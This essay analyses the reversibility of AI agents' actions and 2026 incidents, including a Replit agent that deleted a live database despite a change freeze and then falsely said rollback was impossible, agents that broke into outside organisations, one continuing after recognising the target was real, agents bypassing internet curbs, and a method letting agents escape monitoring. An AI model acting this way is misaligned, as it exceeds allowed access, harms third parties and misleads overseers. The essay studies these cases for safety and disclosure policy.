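Whether an action counts as reversible can also depend on what the agent did earlier. Fetching a web page normally changes nothing. But once an agent has read private records, a request to an outside website could disclose some of them, so Waghmare and Sufi's software treats that request as irreversible unless the site is on an approved list. They applied this rule to recordings of 2,158 agent runs, some of which contained planted attacks. In 29 of the runs where an attack succeeded, they could trace the success to a particular action. Their rule would have required confirmation before that action in all 29 runs, while a simpler rule, which required confirmation only before the agent changed something, would have done so in 18.

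The extra protection added only nine requests for approval across 1,209 harmless runs, raising the total from 1,895 to 1,904. But both rules asked for approval about 1.6 times per harmless run, and people who face that many requests may start approving them without reading. Since Waghmare and Sufi only replayed recordings, nobody knows how users would have answered.

Saving a copy before the agent acts can make more actions restorable and so reduce the need to ask, but it barely helped in these recordings. Only 15 of the 59 additions to files met the conditions for it, and only one of those was in a harmless run. Most of the agents' actions, such as changing a customer's order, couldn't be reversed with a private copy.

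### How far to trust the labels

Waghmare and Sufi's registry covers 536 tools and rates 333 of them as having no effect. Of the other 203, it rates 115, or 57%, as irreversible. The share of agents' actual changes that are irreversible may differ, because the registry rates a tool by its broadest possible effect unless a narrower rule applies, and because an agent may use safe tools far more often than dangerous ones. Still, the figure suggests that developers shouldn't assume an undo exists.

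Toolmakers' own labels are an unreliable guide. When converted into the same five classes, they differed from the registry for 118 of the 481 tools that Waghmare and Sufi could compare, and were more cautious for 85 of those. Ten tools count as harmless read-only tools under their makers' labels but are irreversible according to the registry, and an agent relying on the labels would use them without asking. Another 22 tools count as irreversible under the labels but have no effect according to the registry. Some of these 22 may have blank labels, which the standard fills in with cautious defaults.

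Sufi's later review matched the registry on only about half the tools. It confirmed 28 of the 34 sampled tools that the registry rated as having no effect, and 30 of the 34 that it rated irreversible. The restorable class, in which an agent may act first and report afterwards, matters most to a busy user, but the review confirmed only one of the 31 tools in it. It moved 15 of the others to compensable, ten to hard to recover and five to irreversible.

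If the review is right, a company that relied on the registry would treat irreversible actions as reversible for nearly every tool in that class. Following the review would instead have people approving actions that an agent could safely undo, if the registry is right. The evidence doesn't show which is right, because the registry is a draft that AI helped to write, Sufi mostly approved an AI system's suggestions, and nobody else rated the tools independently. At least one of the AI's suggestions was plainly wrong, because it rated a browser tool as having no effect when the tool has an option that writes a file.

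### Undoing over someone else's work

Even a correct "reversible" label can mislead if other people have changed the same data since the action. In Waghmare and Sufi's file tests, restoring a saved copy erased a later writer's edits. A database test had a similar result. An agent created a table, somebody else added a row to it, and the tester then undid the agent's action by deleting the table. This returned the database to its exact starting state but destroyed the new row. A check that only compared the database before and after would have reported a perfect recovery.

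An attempt to undo an agent's action can also remove someone else's work instead. In one test, an agent recorded a version of some code in Git, a program many programmers use to keep successive versions, and a contributor then recorded another on top of it. The usual command for undoing the latest version removed the contributor's version and left the agent's in place. The contributor's file was still on the disk, so a person who noticed the damage could have repaired it.

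A careful undo first checks whether anything has changed since the agent acted. When the testers used such a check on the table and the code, it left both for a person to deal with. For a single database entry, the undo restored the old value only if the entry still held the agent's value, so a later correction survived. Waghmare and Sufi tried each of these on just two artificial examples, with changes made one at a time, and a busy company database would be a harder test. But regardless of the sample size, the more people build on an agent's change, the less anyone can recover by reversing it, just as withdrawing a model costs more once businesses have adapted to it.

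### A score instead of a class

Reversibility comes in degrees, but the five classes divide it sharply. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) instead scores each action's reversibility from 0 to 1. For every tool that changes something, a person first records which other tool would undo the change, how confident they are in that, and how much would be lost. Before the agent acts, the program looks for a sequence of steps that would undo the action, and scores the sequence by its weakest step. The tested version blocks any action that scores below 0.8.

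For example, suppose an agent tries to book a flight. The person who wrote the rules is 95% confident that a cancellation would work and puts the loss from the fee at 0.2. The score is 0.95 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.76, so the program blocks the booking. An irreversible step scores zero, no matter how well the rest of the sequence works.

The score resembles the recoverable share r, but it can reflect doubt as well as loss. A score of 0.7 might mean that the undo certainly loses 30% of the value, or that its author has doubts about an undo that loses nothing. Scoring by the weakest step also ignores how losses add up. An undo with ten steps that each lose 10% gets the same 0.9 as an undo with only one such step.

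Kang and colleagues tested the program with six AI models on simulated customer service tasks for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. Average task scores rose in only eight of the 18 combinations of model and task type. Four weaker models improved on the airline tasks, by 0.11 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. The two stronger models did worse on those tasks, and one of them, gpt-oss-120B, fell from 0.46 to 0.21 on the shop's tasks. This may be because customers often want things that nobody can exactly reverse, and an agent that refuses those requests fails the task. Kang and colleagues warn that task scores don't measure the harm the program prevented, so the results are better evidence of how caution hurts task performance than of its benefits.

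### The database that came back

In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted the live database of a project belonging to Jason Lemkin, who runs the software business SaaStr, even though he had ordered a freeze on changes. When he asked about recovery, the agent told him that rollback was impossible.

The agent was wrong that the changes could not be rolled back. In posts that LatestLY reproduced, Lemkin wrote on 18 July that he had been told every version of the database was gone, and then that "the rollback did work". Fortune (2025) describes him as recovering the data manually, so the accounts differ on the method but agree that the data was recovered. California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* still repeated the false claim that nobody could roll back the changes, in the same article that reported Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad,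 saying the company had backups.

The agent therefore made both errors. It deleted a live database without permission, as if little depended on it, and then described a recoverable loss as permanent. Lemkin seems to have believed the agent at first. If he hadn't found that rollback worked, he might have spent weeks rebuilding data he could have restored at once.

Lemkin could have checked whether a rollback was possible, because Replit's documentation already described the feature, as The Stack pointed out. When an agent says an action is irreversible or safe, it may just be producing a plausible sentence. The documentation, or a trial on a copy, is better evidence. The documentation also warned that a rollback discards everything after the chosen point, including the user's own edits, so restoring the data this way could have erased Lemkin's later work.

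Masad promised better rollback and a mode in which the agent only plans. He also announced the automatic separation of development databases from live ones. This is probably the most valuable of the three changes because it keeps an agent's mistakes away from data that people need, so there is less to undo.

### Break-ins in 2026

Lemkin noticed the damage quickly and owned the data. In 2026, agents from several developers got into the systems of organisations that had no part in the work, and some of those organisations did not notice.

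| Incident | What the agents reached | Who found it, and when | When those affected heard from the developer | What nobody could restore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's tests, from April | Credentials and data at three organisations | Anthropic, 23–24 July | From 27 July | The secrecy of the data |
| Medicare statistics portal, 18 June | Non-public files | OpenAI, mid-August | 10 September | The secrecy of the files, and 84 days for repairs |
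| Hugging Face, a weekend in July | Internal datasets and credentials | Hugging Face, within days | 20 July | The secrecy of the datasets |

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, recovered fastest. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruders reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials over a weekend, and the company detected them early the following week. It found no sign of tampering with the models it offers to the public. Hugging Face rebuilt the affected machines and revoked and replaced the credentials, but it can't undo the exposure of the datasets.

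This was possible because the company had a log of more than 17,000 events. It used AI to reconstruct what had happened in hours, when this would usually have taken days. Its first attempts failed because commercial AI models have safeguards against attackers, which blocked requests that contained real attack commands. This briefly delayed the repair, until the company switched to an open-weight model running on its own computers.

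Hugging Face published its account of the breach on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI worked out on 20 July that they were probably its own, told Hugging Face the same day and told the public the next day. People familiar with the investigation told Reuters that OpenAI had not noticed the activity until after the FBI knew of the breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026). According to CyberScoop, OpenAI's later technical report traced the behaviour behind the attack to more than two months before it. OpenAI also found that the agents had entered four accounts at four other services, though none of those intrusions was as serious, according to eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (2026).

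The news led Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs in which its models could have reached the internet (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). In six of them, a model had broken into the real systems of an outside organisation while trying to complete a fictional hacking exercise. The earliest dated from April and had gone unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic told the organisations within four days of starting the review. The two it had reached by the end of July had not detected anything.

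The case Anthropic judged the worst of these involved credentials and several hundred rows of data from one company's live database. In another, a model published a malicious software package that was publicly available for about an hour. Fifteen systems ran it, including one at a security company, whose credentials the model then used to get further in. The package registry's defences automatically removed the package, which protected anyone who hadn't yet downloaded it but didn't help the systems that had already run it.

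These losses were probably smaller than if criminals had carried out the same break-ins, because the data ended up with an AI company that wanted to put things right and had no reason to sell it. Withdrawal and repair recover more when the intruder cooperates, which is a reason not to treat these cases as typical of what a harmful agent would do.

The agents' behaviour also affected how much there was to repair. In the third case, a research model concluded that its target was real and stopped. Claude Opus 4.7, an older model, recognised that the target was real in all four of its runs but kept going. Anthropic cautions that three unplanned incidents can't establish that newer models are better at this.

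On 18 June an OpenAI agent gained access to a portal that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It reached non-public files during a training exercise on questions about Australian health data, according to BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal*. The portal held aggregate figures, not patients' medical histories, and OpenAI found no evidence of access to patient records (Jose and Thomas, 2026, *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*). The government's systems missed the intrusion, and OpenAI took several weeks to tell the government what it had found. Accounts differ on whether the agent did anything improper on three other government websites.

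According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which draws on reporting by the Guardian, OpenAI found the activity in mid-August and emailed a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency responsible, on 10 September. Staff read the email the next day, passed it to Australia's cybersecurity authorities on 15 September, and first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September. OpenAI has since said it should have shared its early findings sooner.

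The delay shows why the authority to restore a system matters outside a laboratory. From mid-August until 10 September, the company knew about the intrusion but had no power to repair the portal, and the agency that could repair it didn't know anything was wrong.

### How many more

OpenAI has been searching for other cases, and by 26 September it had notified more than 100 organisations of what it calls "misaligned agent activity", according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). The search covers about 50 petabytes of data, and OpenAI expects it to take months. NDTV's *OpenAI Alerts Over 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* reports that the Hugging Face attack remains the most severe case OpenAI has found. A notice doesn't mean that an organisation suffered serious harm.

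Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that a group of OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki earlier in the year, and that OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters published the story. In a statement reproduced in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI said it had historically treated misalignment (AI behaviour that departs from what its developers intend) largely as a research question. It had handled the Hugging Face case as a security incident, which brought the usual duty to tell those affected. How a company classifies an incident can therefore determine whether the victim gets the chance to undo anything.

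Google was also slow to disclose an incident. Its Gemini model broke into three companies during a test in May, and Google disclosed this in September after the Wall Street Journal inquired, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

### What a late discovery costs

Time matters because a weakness that one agent has found stays open to others until somebody fixes it. Suppose a criminal has a 0.5% chance each day of finding the same weakness. If the owner learns of the weakness after three days, the chance that the criminal has already found it is about 1.5%. After 84 days, the delay in the Medicare case, the chance is about 34%.

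On the same assumption, the chance would already have been about 25% by mid-August, when OpenAI discovered the access. Most of the exposure in this example comes from the two months before anyone noticed. Critics have concentrated on the weeks OpenAI took to tell anyone after that, which are the hardest to excuse and the easiest to eliminate. But a company that wants its agents' actions to be recoverable has to monitor them as they happen, because if it discovers a problem too late, even an immediate apology won't help it recover.

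Spot checks wouldn't have been enough. Six of the 141,006 runs were bad, or about one in 23,500. If Anthropic had read 5,000 runs picked at random, it would have had about an 80% chance of finding nothing wrong.

### Harm before any launch

The Anthropic, Google and Hugging Face break-ins happened during tests, and the Medicare break-in happened during training. In each case, the agent got access to the outside system without a decision to launch a product. A company that saves its careful review for the launch would have reviewed these models too late.

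Anthropic's models were told that their exercise was a simulation without internet access, but this was false because of a misunderstanding with a testing partner. The company believed that nothing the models did would have outside effects, which would put their actions in Waghmare and Sufi's no-effect class, but some of the actions were irreversible. The tests also ran without the safeguards on Anthropic's public models, because they were meant to measure what the models could do. Anthropic says those safeguards would have blocked the behaviour. If so, a single test run could be more dangerous than a single use by a customer, though customers use a model far more often.

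This complicates the case for waiting. The waiting rule assumes that extra checks cost time and money but hurt nobody. If the checks themselves can do lasting harm, the company should add the expected amount, T, to the cost of delay, so that waiting pays when

p × q × (1 − r) × L > D + T.

In the earlier launch example with r = 0.2, waiting avoids $24m of expected harm and costs $10m, so it is worthwhile as long as T is below $14m. A test with a 1% chance of causing $500m of permanent damage has a T of $5m, and the company should still run it. If the chance were 5%, T would be $25m and the test would cause more expected harm than it prevents.

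Skipping the tests would rarely be the right response, because an untested agent could do the same damage when customers use it. Containing the tests better reduces T without reducing what the company learns. Anthropic now wants test environments to meet the same security standard as any other system its models run in. OpenAI used a pause in training to tighten its defences and bar internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

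All this did little known damage, which is a fair point for anyone who thinks companies are too cautious. The organisations replaced their credentials, the portal held no patient records, and OpenAI has found nothing worse than the Hugging Face incident. This is evidence that r was fairly high in these cases. It is weaker evidence about the agents' actions as a whole, because OpenAI hasn't finished searching. The victims also didn't notice most of these break-ins, so we can infer little about the agents' other actions from the lack of reports.

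## Can a disclosed capability be made secret again?

An AI company can't make a capability secret again after revealing it. If the company regrets an announcement, it can delete the web page, but its competitors have already read it. Services Australia faced the same limit with its statistics portal, which it could repair once it knew about the break-in, though it couldn't make the files secret again.

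A company that discloses a capability may show only that something is possible, or it may also explain the method. It may even release the means to do it, such as the model itself or working attack code.

| What people learn | Example | Can the company take it back? |
|---|---|---|
| That something is possible | An announcement that a model can break into web browsers | No |
| How to do it | A paper on the training method | No |
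| The means to do it | Use of the model, or a copy of its weights | It can cut off a model that it hosts, but can't recall published weights |

In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) catalogued ways that spreading true information can cause harm. Some harm comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. A general idea can also be dangerous without the details, because a skilled team can work those out. Bostrom adds that demonstrating something, such as a nuclear bomb, can make others more likely to try to copy it and to succeed.

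A demonstration helps rivals because it makes them less uncertain about whether the research will work. Suppose a project would cost a company $50m and earn it $200m if it worked. If the company puts the chance of success at 20%, it expects to earn $40m and doesn't start. Then a competitor shows a working version without explaining it. The company now puts its own chance at 80%, expects to earn $160m and starts work. If it had already put the chance at 70%, it would have been working on the project anyway, and the demonstration would have changed much less.

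### The most optimistic company decides

If several companies discover the same thing, it becomes public as soon as one of them publishes it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, showed why this leads to too much disclosure even when everyone means well. Each company estimates whether publishing would do more good than harm, and each estimate is partly wrong. The company with the most optimistic estimate publishes, and the others can't keep the discovery secret by holding back.

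For example, suppose four companies have found a technique, and publishing it would do $100m more harm than good. Each company independently estimates the net benefit of publishing, with random errors that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of $100m, and publishes if its estimate is positive. Any one company has about a 16% chance of making that mistake. The chance that all four avoid it is 0.84⁴, or about 50%.

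| Companies that could publish | Chance that at least one does |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 2 | 29% |
| 4 | 50% |
| 10 | 82% |

One remedy is for each company to ask what publishing would be worth if all the others had considered it and decided against it. Bostrom and his co-authors calculate how cautious this should make companies when useful and harmful disclosures are equally common and the stakes are typically about as large as the errors in estimating them. With four companies, each should publish only if its estimate is above one standard deviation, which is $100m in this example. This cuts the chance of harmful publication from 50% to about 9%. A disclosure that would do $100m of good would still go ahead about 94% of the time, because only one of the four estimates has to exceed $100m.

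The calculation assumes the companies make independent mistakes. Companies that read the same papers will tend to be wrong in the same direction, and if their errors were identical, the chance would stay at 16% no matter how many companies there were. The calculation also assumes nobody profits from publishing, but an AI company can attract customers and investors by announcing an impressive capability.

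The curse also works in reverse when any one member of a group can block a step. If all four companies had to agree to a public warning that would do $100m of good, there would be a 50% chance that at least one wrongly refused. A reply called *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* defends people who act alone, and notes that Bostrom and his co-authors concede that history doesn't clearly support their advice.

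One of their examples is hard to judge even now. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium could start a chain reaction and cause an enormous explosion. He decided to tell nobody, though he correctly assumed that other scientists were doing similar experiments. When war broke out, he thought Germany was probably working on a bomb and told colleagues, which set off Britain's project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat. By then he couldn't take the information back, but his silence would have protected the secret only while every other physicist who knew it also kept quiet.

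### OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI showed users only a summary of that reasoning, partly, it said, for competitive advantage. About four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which reasons in a similar way, and published its weights and a paper on how the company trained it. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *The race for "AI Supremacy" is over*, called R1 a competitive alternative to o1, "though not fully adequate".

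DeepSeek would probably have built something like R1 without OpenAI's o1, because it already had much of the method. It trained R1 largely by rewarding correct answers to problems that a program could check, such as mathematics questions. The training algorithm came from DeepSeek's own work on mathematical reasoning, published in February 2024, seven months before o1 appeared. DeepSeek's researchers do credit o1 in their R1 paper with being the first to improve results by having a model reason at greater length. OpenAI's demonstration may have brought R1 forward, but the public record doesn't show by how much.

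According to Marcus, after DeepSeek published R1's method and weights, a Hong Kong lab made a passable but less powerful version before the end of January, using even less training data. That took days, whereas a rival had needed months to match o1 when OpenAI had shown only that such a model was possible. The comparison exaggerates the value of secrecy, because the Hong Kong model was weaker and its makers may have started before R1 came out. Still, it suggests that OpenAI gained some time by hiding its method.

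Marcus also asks how much of China's progress was due to Meta, which had published the weights of its Llama models. DeepSeek reportedly started in language models by retraining one of them. If so, it benefited from an American company's earlier decision to publish its weights, which OpenAI couldn't reverse through secrecy.

### The announcement of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic also tried to disclose a more dangerous capability without making it widely available. On 7 April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave access only to selected partners, through Project Glasswing, so that they could repair important software before attackers had a similar tool. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. In an experiment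 on turning Firefox flaws into working attacks, an older model, Opus 4.6, succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked Mythos Preview for attack code in the evening and had the code by morning.

Carlini and his colleagues also described how they used the model. They ran it in an isolated environment with a short instruction to find a vulnerability, had it rank files by how likely they were to contain one, and had another copy of the model check the results. A thousand such runs on the operating system OpenBSD cost less than $20,000. An attacker could use the same method with any sufficiently capable model. But the researchers withheld the model and the details of unpatched flaws, which made up more than 99% of the flaws it had found.

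For some of these flaws, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a document. The hash doesn't reveal the document, but once the document is published, anyone can check that the two match. Anthropic can therefore prove later that it had written up a flaw by April, without helping attackers in the meantime. Until it publishes the document, outsiders can't tell whether the flaw is real.

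Rival developers probably learned little they could use from the announcement. Carlini and his colleagues wrote that Anthropic hadn't trained the model specifically to attack software, and that its skill came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. Rivals pursuing those improvements were already heading towards the same result. The news was more useful to criminals and defenders who hadn't been following AI closely.

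### What defenders gained

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* update (22 May 2026) reports that about 50 partners had used the model to find more than 10,000 flaws rated high or critical. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 in an earlier version. Other organisations started checking their code with models that were already public. In three weeks, customers of Anthropic's security product used one of these models, Opus 4.7, to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities.

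Progress was much slower in open-source software, where volunteers often do the repairs. Anthropic had told maintainers about an estimated 530 serious flaws, and they had patched 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design fixes.

Later counts of fixes were also low. Patrick Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, checked Anthropic's public ledger after about five months. It listed 202 fixes out of 26,153 findings, while Anthropic's dashboard listed 421. Even the higher figure is less than 2% of the total, though the total includes minor flaws and some that will turn out not to be real. The model also tended to overrate severity. Of the findings that both the model and the maintainers rated, the model put 91.5% in the top two severity categories, while the maintainers put 51.3% there.

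The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, called the project "a fantastic PR move". He denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities, and objected that Anthropic was withholding details and expecting people to trust it. AI Futures complained instead that Anthropic should have released the model to everyone sooner.

Schneier cited no tests for his claim about other models. The British government's AI Security Institute, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, found that Mythos was a step up from earlier models in a field that was already improving rapidly. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* reports that the Institute also found Mythos couldn't reliably attack well-defended networks on its own. The Institute compared Mythos with models available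 by April, so others could have caught up by June, when Schneier was writing.

Anthropic expected its lead to be short, writing in May that many companies would soon have models as capable as Mythos Preview. It launched Fable 5, the more heavily safeguarded version of Mythos 5, to the public nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview. By October, OpenAI's agents had found a serious flaw in software used across the internet, though one discovery can't show exactly when OpenAI's models caught up.

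Schneier's objection to the missing details is harder to answer. Publishing an unpatched flaw would put users of the affected software at risk, but withholding it prevents outsiders from checking how useful the project is. Independent tests such as the Institute's partly solve this, because they let someone outside the company verify a capability without giving it to everybody.

### Secrecy has lasting costs too

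Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues, in *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, point out that a company can't take back what it has disclosed, but if it stays silent it can still disclose later. They think companies that are very uncertain should take this asymmetry into account.

The company may be able to end its silence later, but the harm done in the meantime often can't be undone, as OpenAI's late warning to Services Australia showed. A government that doesn't know what AI systems can do may spend months preparing for the wrong danger. Wasil and his co-authors acknowledge that secrecy can also prevent outside researchers from finding faults.

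A secret may also leak or lose its value while the company keeps it. Garrity found 18 flaws in Anthropic's ledger that somebody had patched before Anthropic reported them. If honest programmers can find a flaw independently, criminals can too. Bostrom notes that trying to suppress information can also backfire, because an adversary may infer that the hidden information is valuable. *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir, became a bestseller when Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it.

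### How security researchers disclose flaws

People who find software flaws usually compromise by telling the software's maker privately, waiting for a fix and then publishing. For example, if attackers who know about a flaw do $1m of damage a day until the maker fixes it, and the fix takes 30 days, publishing immediately could lead to $30m of damage.

- If the finder publishes at once, the damage comes to about $30m.
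- If the finder tells only the maker, and there is a 10% chance that attackers discover the flaw halfway through the 30 days, the expected damage is 10% of $15m, or $1.5m.
- If the finder tells nobody, there is no damage until attackers discover the flaw themselves. The maker then still needs 30 days to fix it, so the damage comes to at least $30m.

Immediate publication and permanent silence can therefore be equally harmful, though the harm from silence comes later. A deadline also prevents the maker from ignoring the report. By convention, researchers publish after 90 days. If a patch arrives sooner, they publish about 45 days after it, so that users have time to install it. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* also lets the company tell third parties or the public without the maker's consent in certain circumstances.

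The Brotli flaw that OpenAI reported in October 2026 is an example of this. Brotli is a Google library that many programs include to compress and decompress data. It treated certain invalid data as incomplete and kept adding bytes to an eight-byte storage area. The extra bytes overwrote other memory, which could crash the program or let an attacker take control of it, according to IBTimes UK's *Google's Brotli Bug Could Let Hackers Hijack Apps* (2026).

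A Google engineer corrected the code on 27 February. He described the change only as a way to "detect and report invalid stream earlier", according to iTnews' *Node2Shell flaw embedded in apps and dev tools far beyond Node.js*. The maintainers didn't realise that the change fixed a security problem, so they issued no new version, and other software kept including the faulty code. OpenAI found the flaw when it had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, The Straits Times reported. Google released corrected versions on 21 October. Node.js, which many websites run on, published its own fix and a public warning the same day.

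Code demonstrating the flaw appeared the next day, although it reportedly gave an attacker control only of a deliberately weakened version of the software, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft and others scramble to patch 'HTTP2Shell' flaw* (2026). A security firm reported real attack traffic on 26 October, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its list of flaws that attackers are using on 27 October (ITmedia, 2026). CISA did not give details of the victims or the scale of the attacks, according to Clubic's *Node2Shell*.

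For nearly eight months anyone could have read the correction, but the first known attacks came within a week of the warning. Bostrom calls this an attention hazard, where drawing attention to information that is already public increases the danger. Without the warning, though, most users would have kept running the faulty code. OpenAI's security tools had recognised what the February change really fixed, and an attacker with similar tools could have done the same. Quietly correcting a flaw without releasing the correction is becoming a less effective way to keep the flaw secret.

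The private stage didn't protect everyone. Microsoft released its fix for .NET, another widely used platform, four days after the warning. At that point, Red Hat still had no corrected packages for several versions of its Linux system, according to iTnews' *Fixes for Google Brotli flaw arrive for Microsoft .NET, PHP and Linux*. Telling more companies in advance would have given them time to prepare, but any of them could have leaked the news.

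### A capability has no patch

The details of the Brotli flaw are of little use to an attacker once users have installed the fix. Learning that AI models are good at finding flaws helps an attacker for much longer, because no fix will remove that ability from models in general.

Companies can still treat specific weaknesses in AI systems like software flaws. METR and Redwood Research, which evaluate AI safety, found a way for OpenAI's agents to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. By the time they made this public in October, OpenAI had told them it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, though neither organisation had verified the fixes.

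For a general capability, defenders have to strengthen whatever it threatens. Project Glasswing does this for software. High or critical flaws that Mythos Preview finds take two weeks to patch on average once somebody works on them. Defending against biological threats is much harder, because a government couldn't protect its population with an update two weeks after a company announced that its model could help design a dangerous virus.

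It is also unclear how long to withhold a capability. Ninety days is usually enough to fix one flaw, but the value of holding back a model depends on how quickly defenders use the time and how soon someone else releases a similar one. If a company has 400 serious flaws to fix and fixes 20 a week, a nine-week head start lets it fix 180. Once attackers can get an equivalent model elsewhere, withholding the original no longer protects the other 220. Anthropic set no date for releasing models like Mythos Preview and said in May that it first needed much stronger safeguards.

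Giving more defenders access speeds up repairs but makes a leak more likely. Project Glasswing started with about 50 partners and later added roughly 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to the Cloud Security Alliance (2026). If each organisation independently had a 1-in-1,000 chance of leaking its findings each month, the chance of at least one leak in a month would be about 5% with 50 organisations and 18% with 200.

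## Does caution hand the lead to careless competitors?

Withholding a model protects people only until another developer releases something similar, and that developer may be less careful. Many people at AI companies conclude that a cautious company has to keep up, because any time it spends on safety helps its most reckless rival. If they are right, the delay cost D is often much larger than the revenue a company loses by waiting, and many decisions to wait are mistakes.

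### Five things that have to happen

For caution to do this kind of harm:

- the delay has to be longer than the company's lead;
- a rival has to use the time to overtake, instead of stumbling or slowing down too;
- that rival has to be more careless;
- it has to stay ahead long enough to matter;
- its being ahead has to make the outcome worse.

Let k be the chance that all five happen, H the loss if they do, and D₀ the ordinary cost of waiting, such as lost revenue. Then

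D = D₀ + k × H.

Suppose a company puts the five chances at 50%, 60%, 50%, 30% and 50%, each on the assumption that the earlier conditions hold. Multiplying them gives k = 2.25%. If H is $1,000m, the rival adds $22.5m to the cost of waiting. In the earlier launch example with r = 0.2, waiting avoided $24m of expected harm and cost $10m. With the rival included, waiting costs $32.5m, so the company should launch. But if the rival has a 10% chance of staying ahead instead of 30%, the total cost falls to $17.5m and the company should wait.

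Splitting a claim into parts can make it look less likely than it is, because people tend to treat the parts as independent. A careless rival may be more likely to overtake because it skips checks. If half of all rivals are careless, and careless ones overtake 80% of the time while careful ones do so 40% of the time, the chance that a rival is careless and overtakes is 40%. Multiplying the share of careless rivals (50%) by the overall rate of overtaking (60%) gives only 30%.

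A delay can also do harm even if no competitor overtakes. If a company is twelve weeks ahead and waits for six, it has only six weeks of lead left for later, when its models may be more dangerous and extra time more useful. D₀ should include that loss. It is a reason to save some of the lead, but only if the company would eventually use it for caution.

### How long the pauses were

OpenAI paused twice in 2026 after its agents got into systems they weren't meant to reach. In August it began a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on models it meant to deploy. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and learns from its scores. OpenAI's largest planned run stayed on hold while the company tried smaller ones, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) dates the restart to 28 August.

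The second pause lasted 11 days, from 20 September to 1 October, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced Model Training After Security Overhaul*. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the incident that prompted it to 2 September, but Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) dates the incident to 20 September, the day the pause began. During the pause, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. KTVU attributes that decision to safety concerns raised by OpenAI's own researchers.

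Anthropic's delay came earlier, at pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. The company postponed it by at least six weeks, from November to January, to make its model weights harder to steal and to improve the next model's alignment. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. The separate 14-day wait before a new frontier model may help build its successors doesn't apply to security, alignment and safety work.

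Anthropic's step, delaying pretraining, withholds no finished model, but some headlines describe it as a pause in releases, including Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Anthropic also held some new models back from general release because its safeguards against misuse weren't good enough, as Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* explains. But it was still releasing models; Tech Trenches notes that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 came out on 9 November.

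Whether these pauses were long enough to lose a lead depends on how far apart the developers are. Amodei says leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models are about four months behind the best closed ones. The table uses three months for "a few months."

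| Pause in 2026 | Length | Share of a 3-month gap (US rivals) | Share of a 4-month gap (open models) | Share of a 6–12 month gap (China) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's training pause, August | 14 days | 15% | 12% | 4–8% |
| OpenAI's second pause, September | 11 days | 12% | 9% | 3–6% |
| Anthropic's wait before a new model helps build the next | 14 days per model | 15% | 12% | 4–8% |
| Anthropic's delay of pretraining | At least 42 days | 46% | 35% | 12–23% |
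| Anthropic's withholding of Mythos, February to June | About 105 days | 115% | 86% | 29–58% |
| OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | No end date when announced | – | – | – |

The withholding of Mythos was the only delay longer than any of these gaps, and the only one whose effect on Anthropic's lead Amodei has described. Tech Trenches reports that he wrote in October that Anthropic had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". But this was a lead in what customers could use, because Anthropic's staff were using Mythos throughout.

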